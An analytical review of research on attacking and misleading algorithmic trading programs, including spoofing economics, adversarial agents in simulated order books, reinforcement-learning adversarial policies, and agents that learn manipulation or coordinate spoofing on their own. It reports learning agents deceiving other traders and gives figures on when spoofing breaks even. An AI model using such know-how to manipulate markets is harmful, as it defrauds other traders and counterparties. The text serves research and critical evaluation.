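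An order added to fool an algorithm is a real offer that another trader may accept. In *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) placed 232,897 Bitcoin orders of the minimum size at the best prices on the exchange Binance during one week, and cancelled each order if the price moved away from it. About 55% of them traded. The chance was as low as 30% when the order joined a long queue and the queue on the other side of the market was short, and above 90% when the order's queue was short and the other was long. A large misleading order lengthens its queue, which makes further orders behind it less likely to trade. But if the price falls through a level, every buy order waiting there trades.

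Even rare accidents of this kind can wipe out the gain from a misleading order. Cartea and colleagues estimated that in April 2023 an order to sell Apple shares at the best price on Nasdaq had a 13% chance of trading within a second when the book was balanced, and 19% when it leaned towards buyers. So a seller who tilts the book with a misleading buy order raises the chance of a sale by about six percentage points. Suppose the misleading order is ten times the size of the genuine one, and each share bought by accident loses as much as each share sold gains. The scheme breaks even if 0.6% of the misleading order trades. A small buy order at the best price of a book that leaned towards buyers had a 12% chance of trading within a second. Only the first few shares of a large order would trade that often, but 0.6% is only six shares in every thousand.

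The attacker can reduce this risk by placing the order further from the best price, where it has less effect. Fabre and Challet measured this trade-off by feeding hypothetical orders to their price predictor. The forecast moved most for orders of at least $50,000 placed within a few hundredths of a percent of the best price. However, they averaged only ten observations for each combination of size and distance, and they measured the change in the forecast, not in the market. They also cite an earlier model by Tao and colleagues in which more distant orders could have a larger effect, so the trade-off may differ between markets.

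The attacker needs the money to honour the orders, because any of them may trade. The tiny cost of Goldblum and colleagues' attacks is an average over many attempts, in which gains and losses offset each other. The total value of the orders, at least $10,000 on average for each Ford model, is a better guide to how much an attacker risks in a single minute.

Orders also take time to arrive. *Latency and Liquidity Risk* (2019) describes the order book as a moving target and criticizes most research on algorithmic trading for assuming no delay. How much the delay matters depends on the attacker's equipment. According to *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets* (2022), the fastest traders can read an update and respond in under a millisecond, while the average time between price changes ranged from 0.18 to 8.38 seconds across the stocks in its data. Quantities change faster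 than prices. Cartea and colleagues' figures imply about 26 new orders and cancellations a second for Apple in a balanced book, or roughly one every 40 milliseconds. A professional firm could calculate its orders from a book that is still current, but somebody with an ordinary internet connection often could not.

Being fast may not be enough if other traders are faster. Byrd, Hybinette and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Low Latency to Order Book Imbalance Trading Strategies*, simulated thousands of traders and found that the profits of those who followed the order book imbalance depended mainly on their speed rank, not on the length of their delay. An attacker who shifts the imbalance and then tries to trade on the consequences would be competing on speed with these traders.

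The attacker also can't tell which of the victim's predictions are worth reversing. If a victim is right 52% of the time about whether the price will rise or fall, reversing every prediction only lowers its accuracy to 48%, because the attack also corrects the victim's mistakes. Nehemya and colleagues point out that a change meant to produce the prediction "rise" may turn an existing "rise" into a "fall". They tried to avoid this by building their perturbation from a balanced set of rises and falls.

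Finally, other traders respond to the attacker's orders. *LOB-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that generate order-book data, says that the response typically drives prices away from the trader who placed the orders. An attacker wants some reactions, though. In Cartea and colleagues' data, market orders to buy Apple shares arrived three times as often when the book leaned towards buyers as when it was balanced, although each order was smaller. But most of those books presumably leaned that way because real buyers were present, so the data do not show whether traders would respond as strongly to a lean created by a single attacker.

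### Miot's simulated market

Miot tried to turn computed samples into actual orders in a small artificial market. Each simulation lasts 200 rounds. At the start of a round, all traders look at the same anonymous order book and decide what to do. They then send their orders and cancellations, and the market matches the orders that can trade.

The simulation has forty investors, about half of whom only buy while the rest only sell. In every round, each investor cancels any order left from the previous round and places a new one at a random price, around 1% below a reference price for buyers and around 1% above it for sellers. The reference price follows the mid-price but cannot move more than 10% in a round. A single market maker places a buy order and a sell order of equal size. Each trader has a stop-loss, and any trader who breaches it is out for the rest of the simulation.

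The market maker is the victim. It adds up all the quantity on each side of the book and sets its two prices as follows:

buy price = best bid × 0.95 × (1 + 0.1 s)

sell price = best ask × 1.05 × (1 + 0.1 s)

Here s is 1 if the book holds more to buy than to sell, −1 if it holds more to sell, and 0 if the two totals are equal. With a best bid of 100 and a best ask of 102, the formula gives these prices:

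| State of the book | s | Market maker's buy price | Market maker's sell price |
|---|---|---|---|
| More to buy | 1 | 104.5 | 117.8 |
| Exactly balanced | 0 | 95.0 | 107.1 |
| More to sell | −1 | 85.5 | 96.4 |

The market maker's bid responds to the direction of the imbalance but not its size. Miot's average quantities imply that each side of the book holds roughly 250 to 300 lots, a lot being the smallest unit of trade. With 271 lots to buy and 270 to sell, the market maker bids 104.5. Adding two lots to the sell side, less than half a percent of the book, lowers the bid to 85.5. With 320 lots to buy and 270 to sell, an attacker could add 40 lots to the sell side without moving the bid from 104.5.

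The table also shows that this is an odd market maker. A normal one earns the gap between its buying and selling prices and avoids crossing other traders' quotes. This one bets heavily on the direction of the market, based only on the sign of the imbalance. When buyers outweigh sellers, it offers to buy at 104.5, although others were just offering to sell at 102. When sellers outweigh buyers, it offers to sell at 96.4, although others were just offering to pay 100.

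### From gradient signs to one-lot orders

The attacker sees the order book but does not know the market maker's formula, so Miot trained a surrogate model, a logistic regression that predicts whether the price will rise or fall in the next round. Its 80 inputs are the prices and quantities at twenty levels on each side of the book, with filler values where the book has fewer levels. The surrogate's precision on test data was about 70%.

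The surrogate may have reached 70% largely by learning how its one target, the market maker, behaves, rather than how prices move in general. When buy orders outweigh sell orders in the book, the market maker bids above the sellers' prices and probably pushes the price up itself. On a real exchange, a model of price moves would reflect thousands of traders at once, so the attacker would have more trouble learning about any particular one.

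Miot next applied the fast gradient sign method to the examples that the surrogate had classified correctly. The method gives 80 signs, one per input, each showing whether increasing or decreasing that input would raise the surrogate's error. Because this calculation can be slow for more complex models, Miot trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the signs directly from the order book.

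For a logistic regression, the random forest has to learn only which of two opposite patterns the gradient's 80 signs follow. The gradient equals (p − y)·w, where p is the predicted probability of a rise, y is 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall, and w is the list of weights. The factor p − y is negative for every rise and positive for every fall, so it either reverses the signs of all the weights or leaves them unchanged, and the adversarial agent in effect chooses between two fixed lists of orders.

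To turn a pattern into orders, the agent ignores the 40 signs that concern prices. At each level, if the sign for the buy quantity is plus, the agent places a one-lot buy order. A minus sign calls for fewer buy orders, but the agent cannot remove other traders' orders, so it places a one-lot sell order at the same level on the other side of the book. It applies the same rule to the sell quantities, with buying and selling swapped. In the next round, it cancels any unfilled orders and starts again. The table shows the four possible results at a single level.

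| Sign for buy quantity | Sign for sell quantity | Orders sent | Change in buy total minus sell total |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | Two buy orders | +2 |
| − | + | Two sell orders | −2 |
| + | + | One buy, one sell | 0 |
| − | − | One buy, one sell | 0 |

The last row shows that translating a computed input into orders can change it substantially. The input computed with the surrogate has less quantity on both sides, but the agent adds to both. For a victim that uses only the totals, an added sell order has the same effect as a missing buy order, but a victim that used individual levels would receive an input quite unlike the computed one.

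If the surrogate gives every buy quantity a positive weight and every sell quantity a negative one, the agent responds to a predicted rise with up to 40 one-lot sell orders, and to a predicted fall with up to 40 one-lot buy orders. Forty lots would be about 7% of the quantity in an average book. The weights may well be mixed, and then some of the orders would cancel each other out.

Timing creates another gap between the sample and the orders. The agent calculates its orders from the current book while the market maker uses that same book to choose its prices. By the time the agent's orders enter, the investors and the market maker have cancelled and replaced all the other orders. The market maker then reads the new book with the agent's orders added, not the sample the agent computed. Those orders push the market maker the intended way only if the new book leans in the same direction as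 the old one.

The timing is also bad for the agent financially. Suppose the book leans towards buyers and the surrogate predicts a rise. The agent offers to sell at 102 and above in the same round that the market maker bids 104.5. Some of the agent's orders will then probably trade, so it will have sold just before the price goes up.

### What the adversary achieved

Miot ran 5,000 simulations, totaling a million rounds, in each of three setups: with no extra trader, with the adversarial agent, and with a random trader who follows the same order rule but picks the signs at random. The table shows the market maker's profit, with the last two columns as percentages of the first.

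| Market maker's profit | No extra trader | With random trader | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 177,000 | 71% | 67% |
| First quartile | 39,000 | 80% | 72% |
| Median | 54,000 | 95% | 92% |
| Third quartile | 199,000 | 70% | 70% |

The adversary cut the market maker's mean profit to 67% of its original level, but random orders alone cut it to 71%, so they account for 29 of the 33 percentage points. A minority of extremely profitable simulations also dominates the mean, which is more than three times the median. At the median, the market maker lost 8% of its profit to the adversary and 5% to the random trader.

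The adversary did more harm than chance would explain. Miot ran the simulations in ten batches of 500 and reports that the median profit was consistently lower with the adversary than with the random trader. If this held in all ten batches, the probability of it happening by luck would be about one in a thousand. Miot concedes, though, that the difference "can be small".

The gap between the adversary's effect and that of random orders is surprisingly small if the attack works through the imbalance, the difference between the two sides of the book. Forty random one-lot orders mostly offset each other and typically shift the imbalance by five or six lots, while an adversary whose orders all push the same way could shift it by up to 40. Miot does not report how far the adversary actually tilted the book, or how often it changed the market maker's sign. Much of the harm may not have come from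 deception. The investors' losses in this market are the market maker's profits, so any additional trader who gives the investors someone else to trade with could reduce those profits.

The adversary lost about 50,000 on average and made the market maker about 58,000 worse off. The investors collected both amounts, which cut their average loss from 4,000 to 2,000. These figures fit a closed market in which one trader's gain is another's loss. Miot did not set out to build a profitable agent, and accepts that doing so would need more work. The attack might still suit a rival who wanted to drive the market maker out of business, or even make money for someone who secretly controlled more than half of the investors' accounts. But Miot doesn't report the random trader's losses, so it is unclear whether the computed orders were a cheaper way of doing harm than random ones.

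Miot calls the adversary's actions "difficult to notice" but tests no detector. Each order is tiny compared with the 16 to 19 lots usually waiting at the better prices. But an investor sends one order per round and the market maker sends two, while the adversary sends up to 40, so the adversary could account for almost half of all orders in the market. It also cancels every order that does not trade. An exchange that counted orders by account would find the sender immediately, even though the orders are hard to notice in the anonymous book.

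### How far the result rests on the market maker's rule

A market maker that reacted in proportion to the imbalance would be much harder to attack. If s in the formula were the imbalance as a fraction of the whole book, the two added lots that cut the bid from 104.5 to 85.5 in the earlier example would lower it by less than 0.04. Starting from a balanced book of 270 lots on each side, 40 extra sell lots would lower it by about 0.66. The attack would still push the bid in the direction the attacker wants, but it would have to move far more quantity to do comparable harm.

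Evidence from real markets favours the gradual version. In Gould and Bonart's regressions, the chance of a price rise changes smoothly with the imbalance, so a one-lot change in a large queue should barely alter the forecast. Cartea and colleagues assume in their model that single-unit orders have little or no effect on the imbalance, and that only a large order tilts the book.

Miot's design is partly defensible, because every trading program must eventually decide whether to trade and so has a threshold where its behaviour changes abruptly. Cartea and colleagues sort order books into three categories, with boundaries at imbalances of −1/3 and 1/3, and a single share could change the behaviour of a program that used such categories. But a sensible program places its threshold where trading and not trading are about equally attractive, so being pushed across it costs little. Miot's market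 maker changes its prices by about 20% at the point where the book contains the least information about direction, so the damage from crossing that threshold comes from the poor rule as much as from the attack.

The victim's rule is also easy to guess. The sign of total buy quantity minus total sell quantity is a linear function of the inputs followed by a cutoff, which a logistic regression can represent. When the book has no more than twenty levels on each side, the surrogate's inputs contain everything needed to reproduce the rule. Because attacker and victim share both the inputs and the form of the model, the experiment is a very mild test of whether attacks transfer between models.

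Miot could have separated the gradient's contribution from the rule's by including a third kind of attacker that places 40 one-lot orders on the lighter side of the book. A human spoofer would think of this without machine learning. If this attacker did as much harm as the adversary, the surrogate and the gradient would have added nothing.

### Miot's two conditions for real markets

Miot makes success in real markets depend on two conditions: attackers must find adversarial samples, and they must find agents that can create them.

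For the first condition, Miot relies mainly on theory, especially a theorem by Fawzi and colleagues whose assumptions fit market data poorly. The experiment also shows that, as the size of the changes grows, computed changes reduce the surrogate's accuracy much faster than random noise does. This confirms that a logistic regression with 80 inputs has adversarial samples, which was already very likely. It does not test whether those samples fool the market maker, because Miot gives the market maker only the orders that remain after the translation. The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues on recorded Nasdaq data are stronger evidence for the first condition.

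Miot's original contribution concerns the second condition. The agent places real orders within the simulation, without knowing the future or the victim's formula. Its orders can be filled and it bears the losses, yet it still harms the victim slightly more than a random trader does. A test that edits the input directly has none of these features. But the experiment leaves out most of what makes the task hard on an exchange. The market maker is the only other trader that looks at the quantities in the book, so nobody else can exploit the agent's orders or compete for the market maker's business. All traders act at the same speed. Old orders disappear after each round, so the agent never waits behind orders left from earlier rounds.

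Miot concludes that adversarial agents "might exist in practice". The agent in the simulation loosely follows a surrogate model's gradient and causes a little extra damage at great expense to itself. It does not reproduce the samples it started from, and an attacker who learned by trial and error would not need those samples.

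## Can an agent learn to attack another trader just by trading?

Miot's adversary started from a computed input and looked for orders that would approximate it. An attacker can skip that step and use reinforcement learning to train an agent, rewarding it whenever a particular victim does badly. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions an adversarial policy. The agent acts in the same environment as the victim, which responds to the agent's actual actions rather than to edited data.

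Training such an agent is an ordinary learning problem as long as the victim doesn't change. A fixed victim reacts to the same situation with the same probabilities, so the agent can treat it as part of the environment. The agent tries actions, gets more reward the worse the victim does, and shifts towards the actions that earn the most reward over a whole episode. It doesn't need the victim's gradient or settings.

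Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the method in contests between simulated robots. In one contest, the victim has to get past an opponent and cross a finish line. The adversarial opponent never stood up and its movements looked random, but it stopped the victim 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. Training the adversaries took less than 3% as many time steps as training the victims.

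In a contest of this kind, the attacker knows which opponent it faces and can tell from the result how that opponent did. A trader on an exchange doesn't know whom it is trading against, and it sees its own profit but not anyone else's. An attacker that wants to harm one particular trader must find another source for its reward.

### An adversary on a simulated exchange

Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, trained an attacker whose reward came from inside the victim. They attacked three reinforcement-learning trading programs in ABIDES. The baseline program uses a single neural network. The ensemble program runs three learning algorithms and follows whichever is performing best. The industrial program, from a company that worked with the researchers, resembles the ensemble but has improvements that the company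 keeps secret. The researchers trained each victim first, then saved its best version and left it unchanged.

The simulated market has one market maker and many other traders, some trading at random and others following price trends. Ataiefard and Hemmati used three configurations from the simulator's developers, with different numbers of each kind of trader. An episode lasts one trading day, from 9:30 to 16:00, and both victim and adversary can act every 20 milliseconds. Each victim went through about 50 episodes in each configuration.

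The adversary starts with the same budget as the victim. At every step it receives its own cash and holdings, the ten best prices on each side of the book with their quantities, and three common indicators of price trends. It also receives the victim's output and the profit from the victim's latest action. Its reward is:

R = α · (Balance + P − P̂) + |π(a|S) − π(â|Ŝ)|

S is the state of the market before the adversary's order and Ŝ is the state after it. The victim chooses action a in the first state and â in the second, and π is the probability that its network gives to the chosen action. The last term therefore rewards the adversary for changing the probability given to whichever action the victim chooses. Balance is the adversary's cash, P and P̂ are the values of a portfolio before and after the adversary's action, and α sets the weight of money in the total.

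The formula has two weaknesses. First, the paper does not make clear whose portfolio P refers to. The researchers' explanation fits the victim's portfolio better, because the formula would then reward the victim's losses. If P is the adversary's portfolio, the formula rewards the adversary for reducing the value of its own holdings. Second, the last term is an absolute value, so it rewards a change that helps the victim as much as one that harms it.

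The table gives the results for each victim in each of the three configurations. The last column shows the share of the victim's losses that came from trading directly with the adversary.

| Victim and configuration | Mean reward without attack | Mean reward under attack | Change in victim's output | Fall in victim's returns | Adversary's portfolio loss | Losses from direct trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
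| Baseline, 1 | 0.541 | −0.484 | 46.9% | 82.9% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| Baseline, 2 | 0.318 | −1.093 | 47.3% | 95.4% | 13.8% | 12.1% |
| Baseline, 3 | 0.332 | −1.146 | 39.8% | 85.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| Ensemble, 1 | 0.727 | −0.051 | 30.2% | 74.1% | 28.5% | 14.3% |
| Ensemble, 2 | 0.611 | −0.823 | 27.4% | 75.3% | 27.8% | 14.2% |
| Ensemble, 3 | 0.698 | −0.983 | 28.5% | 73.9% | 21.5% | 15.4% |
| Industrial, 1 | 0.598 | −0.291 | 22.1% | 71.1% | 37.7% | 10.1% |
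| Industrial, 2 | 0.919 | −1.094 | 16.2% | 63.7% | 39.2% | 14.0% |
| Industrial, 3 | 0.859 | −0.432 | 25.3% | 65.7% | 43.2% | 13.1% |

Across the nine pairings, the victims' average reward fell from 0.623 to −0.711. For each of the three victims, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. Over a whole day, the victims' returns fell by 64–95%. The paper's abstract gives higher figures, up to 139%, but these measure the fall in profit at individual steps.

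The rewards and returns are inconsistent. For the baseline and ensemble programs, the reward is the change in portfolio value from one step to the next. A negative average reward would mean that the portfolio lost value over the day, so returns should have fallen by more than 100%, but they fell by 74–95%, which still leaves a profit. The industrial program's results in configuration 2 are also puzzling, because its reward fell the most of all nine pairings but its returns fell the least. The returns are probably more reliable, since the researchers ran each simulated day twice in parallel, with and without the adversary.

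### What the attack cost

Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that the attack is cheap because the adversary's percentage loss is smaller than the victim's. But the victim's loss is measured as a share of its profit, and the adversary's as a share of its starting budget. Against the industrial program, the adversary lost 40% of its budget on average and cut the victim's returns by 67%. Since both began with the same amount, the two losses would be equal only if the victim would otherwise have earned 60% of its starting budget in a single day. For the baseline program, the required return is 19%. Unless the victims were extraordinarily profitable, the adversary lost far more money than it cost them. In Miot's market, the two losses were roughly equal.

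Only 10–18% of the victims' losses came from direct trades with the adversary. Ataiefard and Hemmati infer that the adversary harmed the victims mainly by pushing the order book into states unlike those in their training, where they made bad decisions.

Market impact could explain the same figure. An adversary that loses two-fifths of its budget in a day has presumably traded heavily, and heavy trading moves prices and uses up waiting orders. The victim then pays more when it buys and receives less when it sells, whoever it trades with, even if its judgement is unchanged. The simulated trend-followers would make each price move larger. The victims' outputs changed by 16–47% on average, but this doesn't rule out market impact, because a competent trader also changes its decisions when prices change.

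A comparison with random trading would have helped separate the two explanations. In Miot's market, a random trader did most of the damage that the adversary did. Ataiefard and Hemmati did not run a random trader with the same budget, so nobody can tell how much of the 64–95% required learning.

### What the adversary was told

In the experiment, the adversary receives information it could not get on an anonymous exchange, although the abstract describes an attack "with no extra access to the trading agent".

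The attacking agent sees the victim's decisions. Ataiefard and Hemmati say that such decisions are public on many trading platforms, which is a reasonable assumption where the platform shows which account made each trade. On an anonymous exchange, the attacker would have to pick out the victim's orders from everyone else's, perhaps by their usual size or timing. Any mistakes would teach the agent to influence the wrong traders.

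The reward requires even more information, because it uses the probabilities inside the victim's network. A platform that published every account's orders would show that the victim had bought, but not whether its network had given buying a probability of 55% or 90%. The reward formula also compares the victim's output at the same moment with and without the adversary's order. A simulator can calculate both outputs, but only one of them occurs on an exchange.

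An attacker could train against an imitation of the victim. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) describes a method for two-player games in which the attacker learns to imitate the victim while training the adversarial policy. The attacker could test the imitation as often as it liked, including on orders it never sent. But it would need a record of the victim's decisions to build the imitation, so on an anonymous exchange it would still have to know which orders were the victim's.

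The third assumption, that the victim never adapts, is the most realistic over short periods. A firm may well leave a model unchanged for days, and the researchers trained the adversary on only four days of market data. Over longer periods, the firm would notice that most of its profit had disappeared and could retrain the model or switch it off. The attacker would then have to train a new adversary, after losing up to 43% of its budget for each day of the attack.

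A firm could also prepare its program by training it against adversarial policies, as Gleave and colleagues suggest, which might expose weaknesses that training against ordinary opponents misses. Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025) note in *When AI Trading Agents Compete* that Gašperov and Kostanjčar (2021) used an adversarial agent to make a trading program more robust. But training against one adversary may not protect a program from others. Ataiefard and Hemmati cite earlier research in which agents came to depend on the opponents they had trained with and failed against new ones.

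### Manipulation learned from profit alone

An agent whose reward is its own profit needs none of this information, because every trader knows its own profit. No one gives it a target, but it may learn that misleading other traders is profitable. Several studies report this, though how much each result means depends on what the researchers built into the market.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) specifies nearly everything in advance. It represents a trader's progress towards a profit target as movement on a six-cell grid. One cell is the target and another is blocked, representing a contract the trader can't buy because too few people are selling. Honest actions move the trader one cell at a time, while spoofing actions can also move the blocked cell out of the way. From one starting cell, the trader needs four steps to reach the target honestly and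 two by spoofing.

The researchers supplied both the spoofing action and its effect, so the program did not discover spoofing but only worked out when to use it. It used value iteration, which calculates the best action in every cell from complete knowledge of the rules, so it did not need trial and error. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation might not have been optimal on a more complex grid, in which case they would have had no manipulation to analyse.

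Their more useful result is that raising the cost of a spoofing action from 1 to 4.53 left only honest actions optimal. Making spoofing unreliable was a weaker deterrent. Even when spoofing shifted the blocked cell only 10% of the time, it was still among the optimal actions in some positions.

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) gave the trading program no manipulative actions to choose from. It could only buy one share, sell one share or do nothing, and it made this choice 800 times in each simulated session. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most profitable lists of actions, recombines them and makes random changes. The algorithm started with 10,000 random lists and ran for 1,500 generations, a total of 15 million simulated sessions.

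The best list starts with heavy buying, which drives the price up. The price keeps rising after the buying slows, and the program then sells at the higher price. The program manipulates the price through real trades, without placing misleading orders and cancelling them.

Mizuta did build a market that amplifies price moves. Each of the 900 other traders weighed the gap between the price and a fixed fundamental value, the recent trend, and random noise. Mizuta drew the weight for the trend from a range up to 100 and the other two weights from ranges up to 1. Once the program's purchases had started a rise, the trend-followers continued it. The program could also hold or owe any number of shares.

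Mizuta repeated the search in a market where the program's trades had no effect on the price, as in a replay test. The program no longer manipulated the market, and it mostly bought because the price was below the fundamental value. A firm that trains its program only on recorded data is therefore unlikely to produce a manipulator of this kind by accident, though it might if it trains the program in a simulator where trades move the price.

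All 15 million sessions replayed the same market, with the same traders and the same random numbers. The search produced one list of 800 actions for a future the algorithm had already seen, with no rule for responding to a different market. Mizuta also ran the search only once. He argues, correctly, that a single example is enough to show that such a discovery is possible, but it gives little indication of how easily a program would make the discovery in a market it had not seen before.

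### Spoofing without a spoofing action

Cartea and colleagues made a stronger case by proving when spoofing is a market maker's best strategy. At each step, the market maker can place a small or a large order at the best price, trade one unit immediately, or do nothing. Orders that do not trade expire before the next step. Spoofing requires a sequence of these actions, in which a large buy order is followed by a sell order, or the reverse.

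The market maker's reward at each step is the change in its wealth minus α·q², where q is the number of shares it holds or owes and α sets the size of the penalty for doing so. If it has shares to sell, it can offer them immediately, or it can first place a large buy order, wait for the order book to shift towards buyers, and then offer the shares when more people want to buy.

Cartea and colleagues proved that this detour is optimal for some values of α under two conditions. Roughly, a sell order must be more likely to trade than a buy order when the book leans towards buyers, and less likely when it leans towards sellers. Apple shares met both conditions easily. When the book leaned towards buyers, a sell order had a 19% chance of trading within a second and a buy order had a 12% chance. When it leaned towards sellers, the chances were 10% and 22%. All six Nasdaq stocks in the study met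 the conditions, whether the market maker acted every half second, one second or five seconds.

The proof applies to any algorithm that finds the best strategy, so it is more general than a result from one training run. It does not show how long an algorithm would take to find that strategy, or how much money it would lose while searching.

The basic model's main assumption is that a large buy order always tilts the book towards buyers at the next step, even though the order itself has expired by then. Cartea and colleagues explain that other traders respond to it by adding buy orders of their own. They then let the large order fail some of the time. For their conditions to still guarantee spoofing, the order must succeed 50–80% of the time for most of the stocks, depending on the stock, and 80–96% of the time for Cisco and Intel. Whether a real order would succeed that often is an open question,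 because the Nasdaq data do not isolate the effect of a single trader's order.

Two simplifications in the model also make spoofing look safer than it is. First, at most one unit of a large order can trade, whereas on an exchange a falling price can fill the whole order, which is the worst outcome for the market maker. Second, the model leaves out this kind of price move, because the fundamental value moves independently of the order book.

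Some of the strategies that count as spoofing in the model do not depend on cancelling the large order. In the example that Cartea and colleagues plot for Amazon shares, spoofing was optimal only when the market maker preferred the large buy order to be filled. The market maker would then own an extra share and have a better chance of selling it at once for a profit. A regulator would find it hard to prove that such a market maker intended to cancel the order.

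Two other results suggest when to expect spoofing. A market maker that tolerates large holdings spoofs more, because an accidental trade is less of a problem for it. A narrower spread makes spoofing less attractive, because it reduces the gain from waiting for a limit order to trade instead of trading immediately.

Other learning experiments also indicate that the market has to offer an opportunity for manipulation. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2023) found that a simple profit-seeking agent discovered spoofing in a simulated market. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) found that none of the methods it tested could identify opportunities for manipulation when prices were very volatile.

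### Losing money on the market and gaining elsewhere

The adversarial traders in the studies by Miot and by Ataiefard and Hemmati lost money, so normally only a saboteur would use such an attack. But a trader can accept these losses if the attack brings larger gains outside the market. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a trader whose other holdings depend on a benchmark, a reference value calculated from trades in the market. Many contracts use benchmarks for settlement, and traders have manipulated these benchmarks before, most famously the LIBOR interest rate.

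The researchers built in the outside holdings and the rule that calculates the benchmark. The other traders use very simple strategies and have no stake in the benchmark. Some versions of the manipulator also follow simple rules, while others learn to trade through deep reinforcement learning.

The manipulator did worse in the market itself but gained significantly more from the benchmark. The matching losses fall on people whose contracts lose money when the benchmark moves the manipulator's way, and they may not trade in the market at all. The manipulator only has to make trades that enter the benchmark calculation, so it doesn't need to fool anyone's prediction model.

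An adversarial agent that loses $50,000 moving a price can still make its owner money if the move is worth $500,000 on a contract elsewhere, so its trading losses alone don't show that the attack failed. The same might be true of an attack on a particular trading program, if the program's mistakes moved the price far enough. None of the experiments on adversarial policies has tested attacking a program to profit from a contract elsewhere.

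### Learning to profit from a large order

A trader can also exploit an algorithm by anticipating its next orders, without misleading it. Large investors usually split a big order into small pieces to limit its effect on the price. The simplest method sends equal pieces at regular intervals, which makes the remaining orders easy to predict. Jafree and colleagues tested whether a market maker could learn to profit from this.

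The simulator generates orders statistically, with each order making further ones more likely, so the market reacts to what the agents do. The price impact of the large order followed patterns that other researchers have measured in real markets. The market maker used reinforcement learning to learn to place and cancel orders at the best prices. It also received a signal showing whether the large order was present and whether it was a buy or a sell.

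The researchers measured the market maker's success by its Sharpe ratio, which is average profit divided by the variability of profit. When the large order was a buy order, the ratio rose from 40 before the order to 150 during it. When it was a sell order, the ratio fell from 38 to −5. These are averages over 20 simulated episodes for each direction.

A market maker that had learned to use the signal would hold more shares before a rise and fewer before a fall. The median holding here was six shares when the large order was buying, four when it was selling and none when it was absent. Because the market maker held shares whether the order was buying or selling, it gained when the price rose and lost when the price fell. An earlier version without the signal showed a similar imbalance in a different test, with ratios of 59 against a buyer and 4 against a seller. Much of the profit may therefore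 come from a tendency to hold shares rather than an ability to exploit the order.

Further training made the agent worse. After 246 episodes, its median holding was two shares whether the large order was a buy or a sell, and the researchers went back to the version from episode 140 for their tests.

The large investor was not harmed either. Without the market maker, a large purchase cost 7.05 hundredths of a percent more than it would have at the starting price, and a large sale brought in 10.36 hundredths less. With the trained market maker, these costs fell to 0.24 and 2.31. One likely reason is that the market maker gave the investor another party to trade with. So the agent did not learn to raise its counterpart's costs, even though it knew exactly what that counterpart was doing, which it could not know on an anonymous exchange.

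### Several traders learning at once

All of these experiments train one agent against traders that do not learn, but on a real exchange other traders may be learning too. Cartea and colleagues examined this by letting two market makers use their strategies in the same market.

When the algorithms had learned separately, the amount of spoofing depended on the market makers' initial holdings. If they started with no shares or with opposite positions, there was more spoofing than either would have done alone, because each exploited the imbalance in orders that the other created. If they started with the same position, they interfered with each other and there was less spoofing. With Cisco shares, half-second steps and no initial holdings, each market maker spoofed about 41 times in 50 steps. When the algorithms kept learning while trading together, they learned to coordinate, sometimes with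 one market maker placing misleading orders and the other benefiting from them.

No test of a single algorithm would have revealed this coordination. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. The threats they list include market manipulation and deception of other agents, but they aim to anticipate dangers not yet widely observed in practice. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object that developers still test AI systems in isolation. They recommend testing for manipulation in simulations with several agents and studying how well those simulations match the behaviour of deployed systems.

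## Do results from a simulator hold in a real market?

None of the attacks on trading programs described so far ran on a live exchange or in an exchange's test market, so these studies don't show whether the attacks would work in a real market. The available evidence is indirect and comes from what simulators leave out, how closely their output resembles recorded data, and how they react when a new trader adds orders.

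### What simulators leave out

A replay test leaves out other traders' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect market impact. Direct impact is the mechanical effect of an order, such as a purchase using up the shares on sale, and researchers can calculate it from a recorded order book. Indirect impact arises when other traders change their behaviour in response, which recorded data cannot show.

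Leaving out indirect impact can bias a test in either direction. Spoofing relies on other traders following a misleading order, so it looks weaker in a replay, where nobody follows, than it would in a real market. An attack that only has to mislead one program, like the attacks Goldblum and colleagues replayed, looks cheaper than it would be in a real market, because nobody in the replay moves the price away from the attacker or exploits its orders.

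Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, measured how a trader's own impact on prices affects its profit. In their simulator, which they fitted to recorded data for US shares priced around $30, heavy buying makes later sales more likely, which pushes the price back down. They ran a strategy that trades whenever the imbalance at the best prices exceeds 0.85. The strategy made less profit when its trades affected later prices than when the simulator ignored them, and the gap grew with the size of its holdings. A test without this feedback therefore overstates the results of any attacker who has to trade heavily.

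A simulator also needs a rule for when a waiting order trades. Albers and colleagues criticise earlier studies for assuming that a limit order trades as soon as the next opposite market order arrives, as though it were always first in its queue. This assumption overstates the chance that an order trades. It makes the attack look weaker when applied to the misleading order, which the attacker hopes will not trade, and stronger when applied to the genuine order on the other side of the book. A test also makes the attack look stronger if it ends with the genuine order still waiting. Fabre and Challet assume that a spoofer in this position must trade at the other side's price, which costs the spread.

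Even a simulator fitted to recorded orders may make the attack look safer than it is. Albers and colleagues report that about 50% of their own orders traded when the book was balanced, but they cite an estimate by Lokin and Yu of less than 2% for other traders' orders. Traders in the records could cancel for private reasons, while Albers and colleagues cancelled only when the price moved away. A misleading order that stays in the book may therefore be far more likely to trade than the records suggest.

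Delay matters most when several traders respond to the same signal. Noble and colleagues found that the gaps between order-book events cluster around 29 microseconds, which they interpret as the time the fastest traders need to see a change and get an order to the exchange. About a quarter of events follow the previous one too quickly to be a response to it. Some of these are coincidences, but others come from races to act on the same information. The fastest reactions occur disproportionately when the book is very lopsided, a state spoofers try to create.

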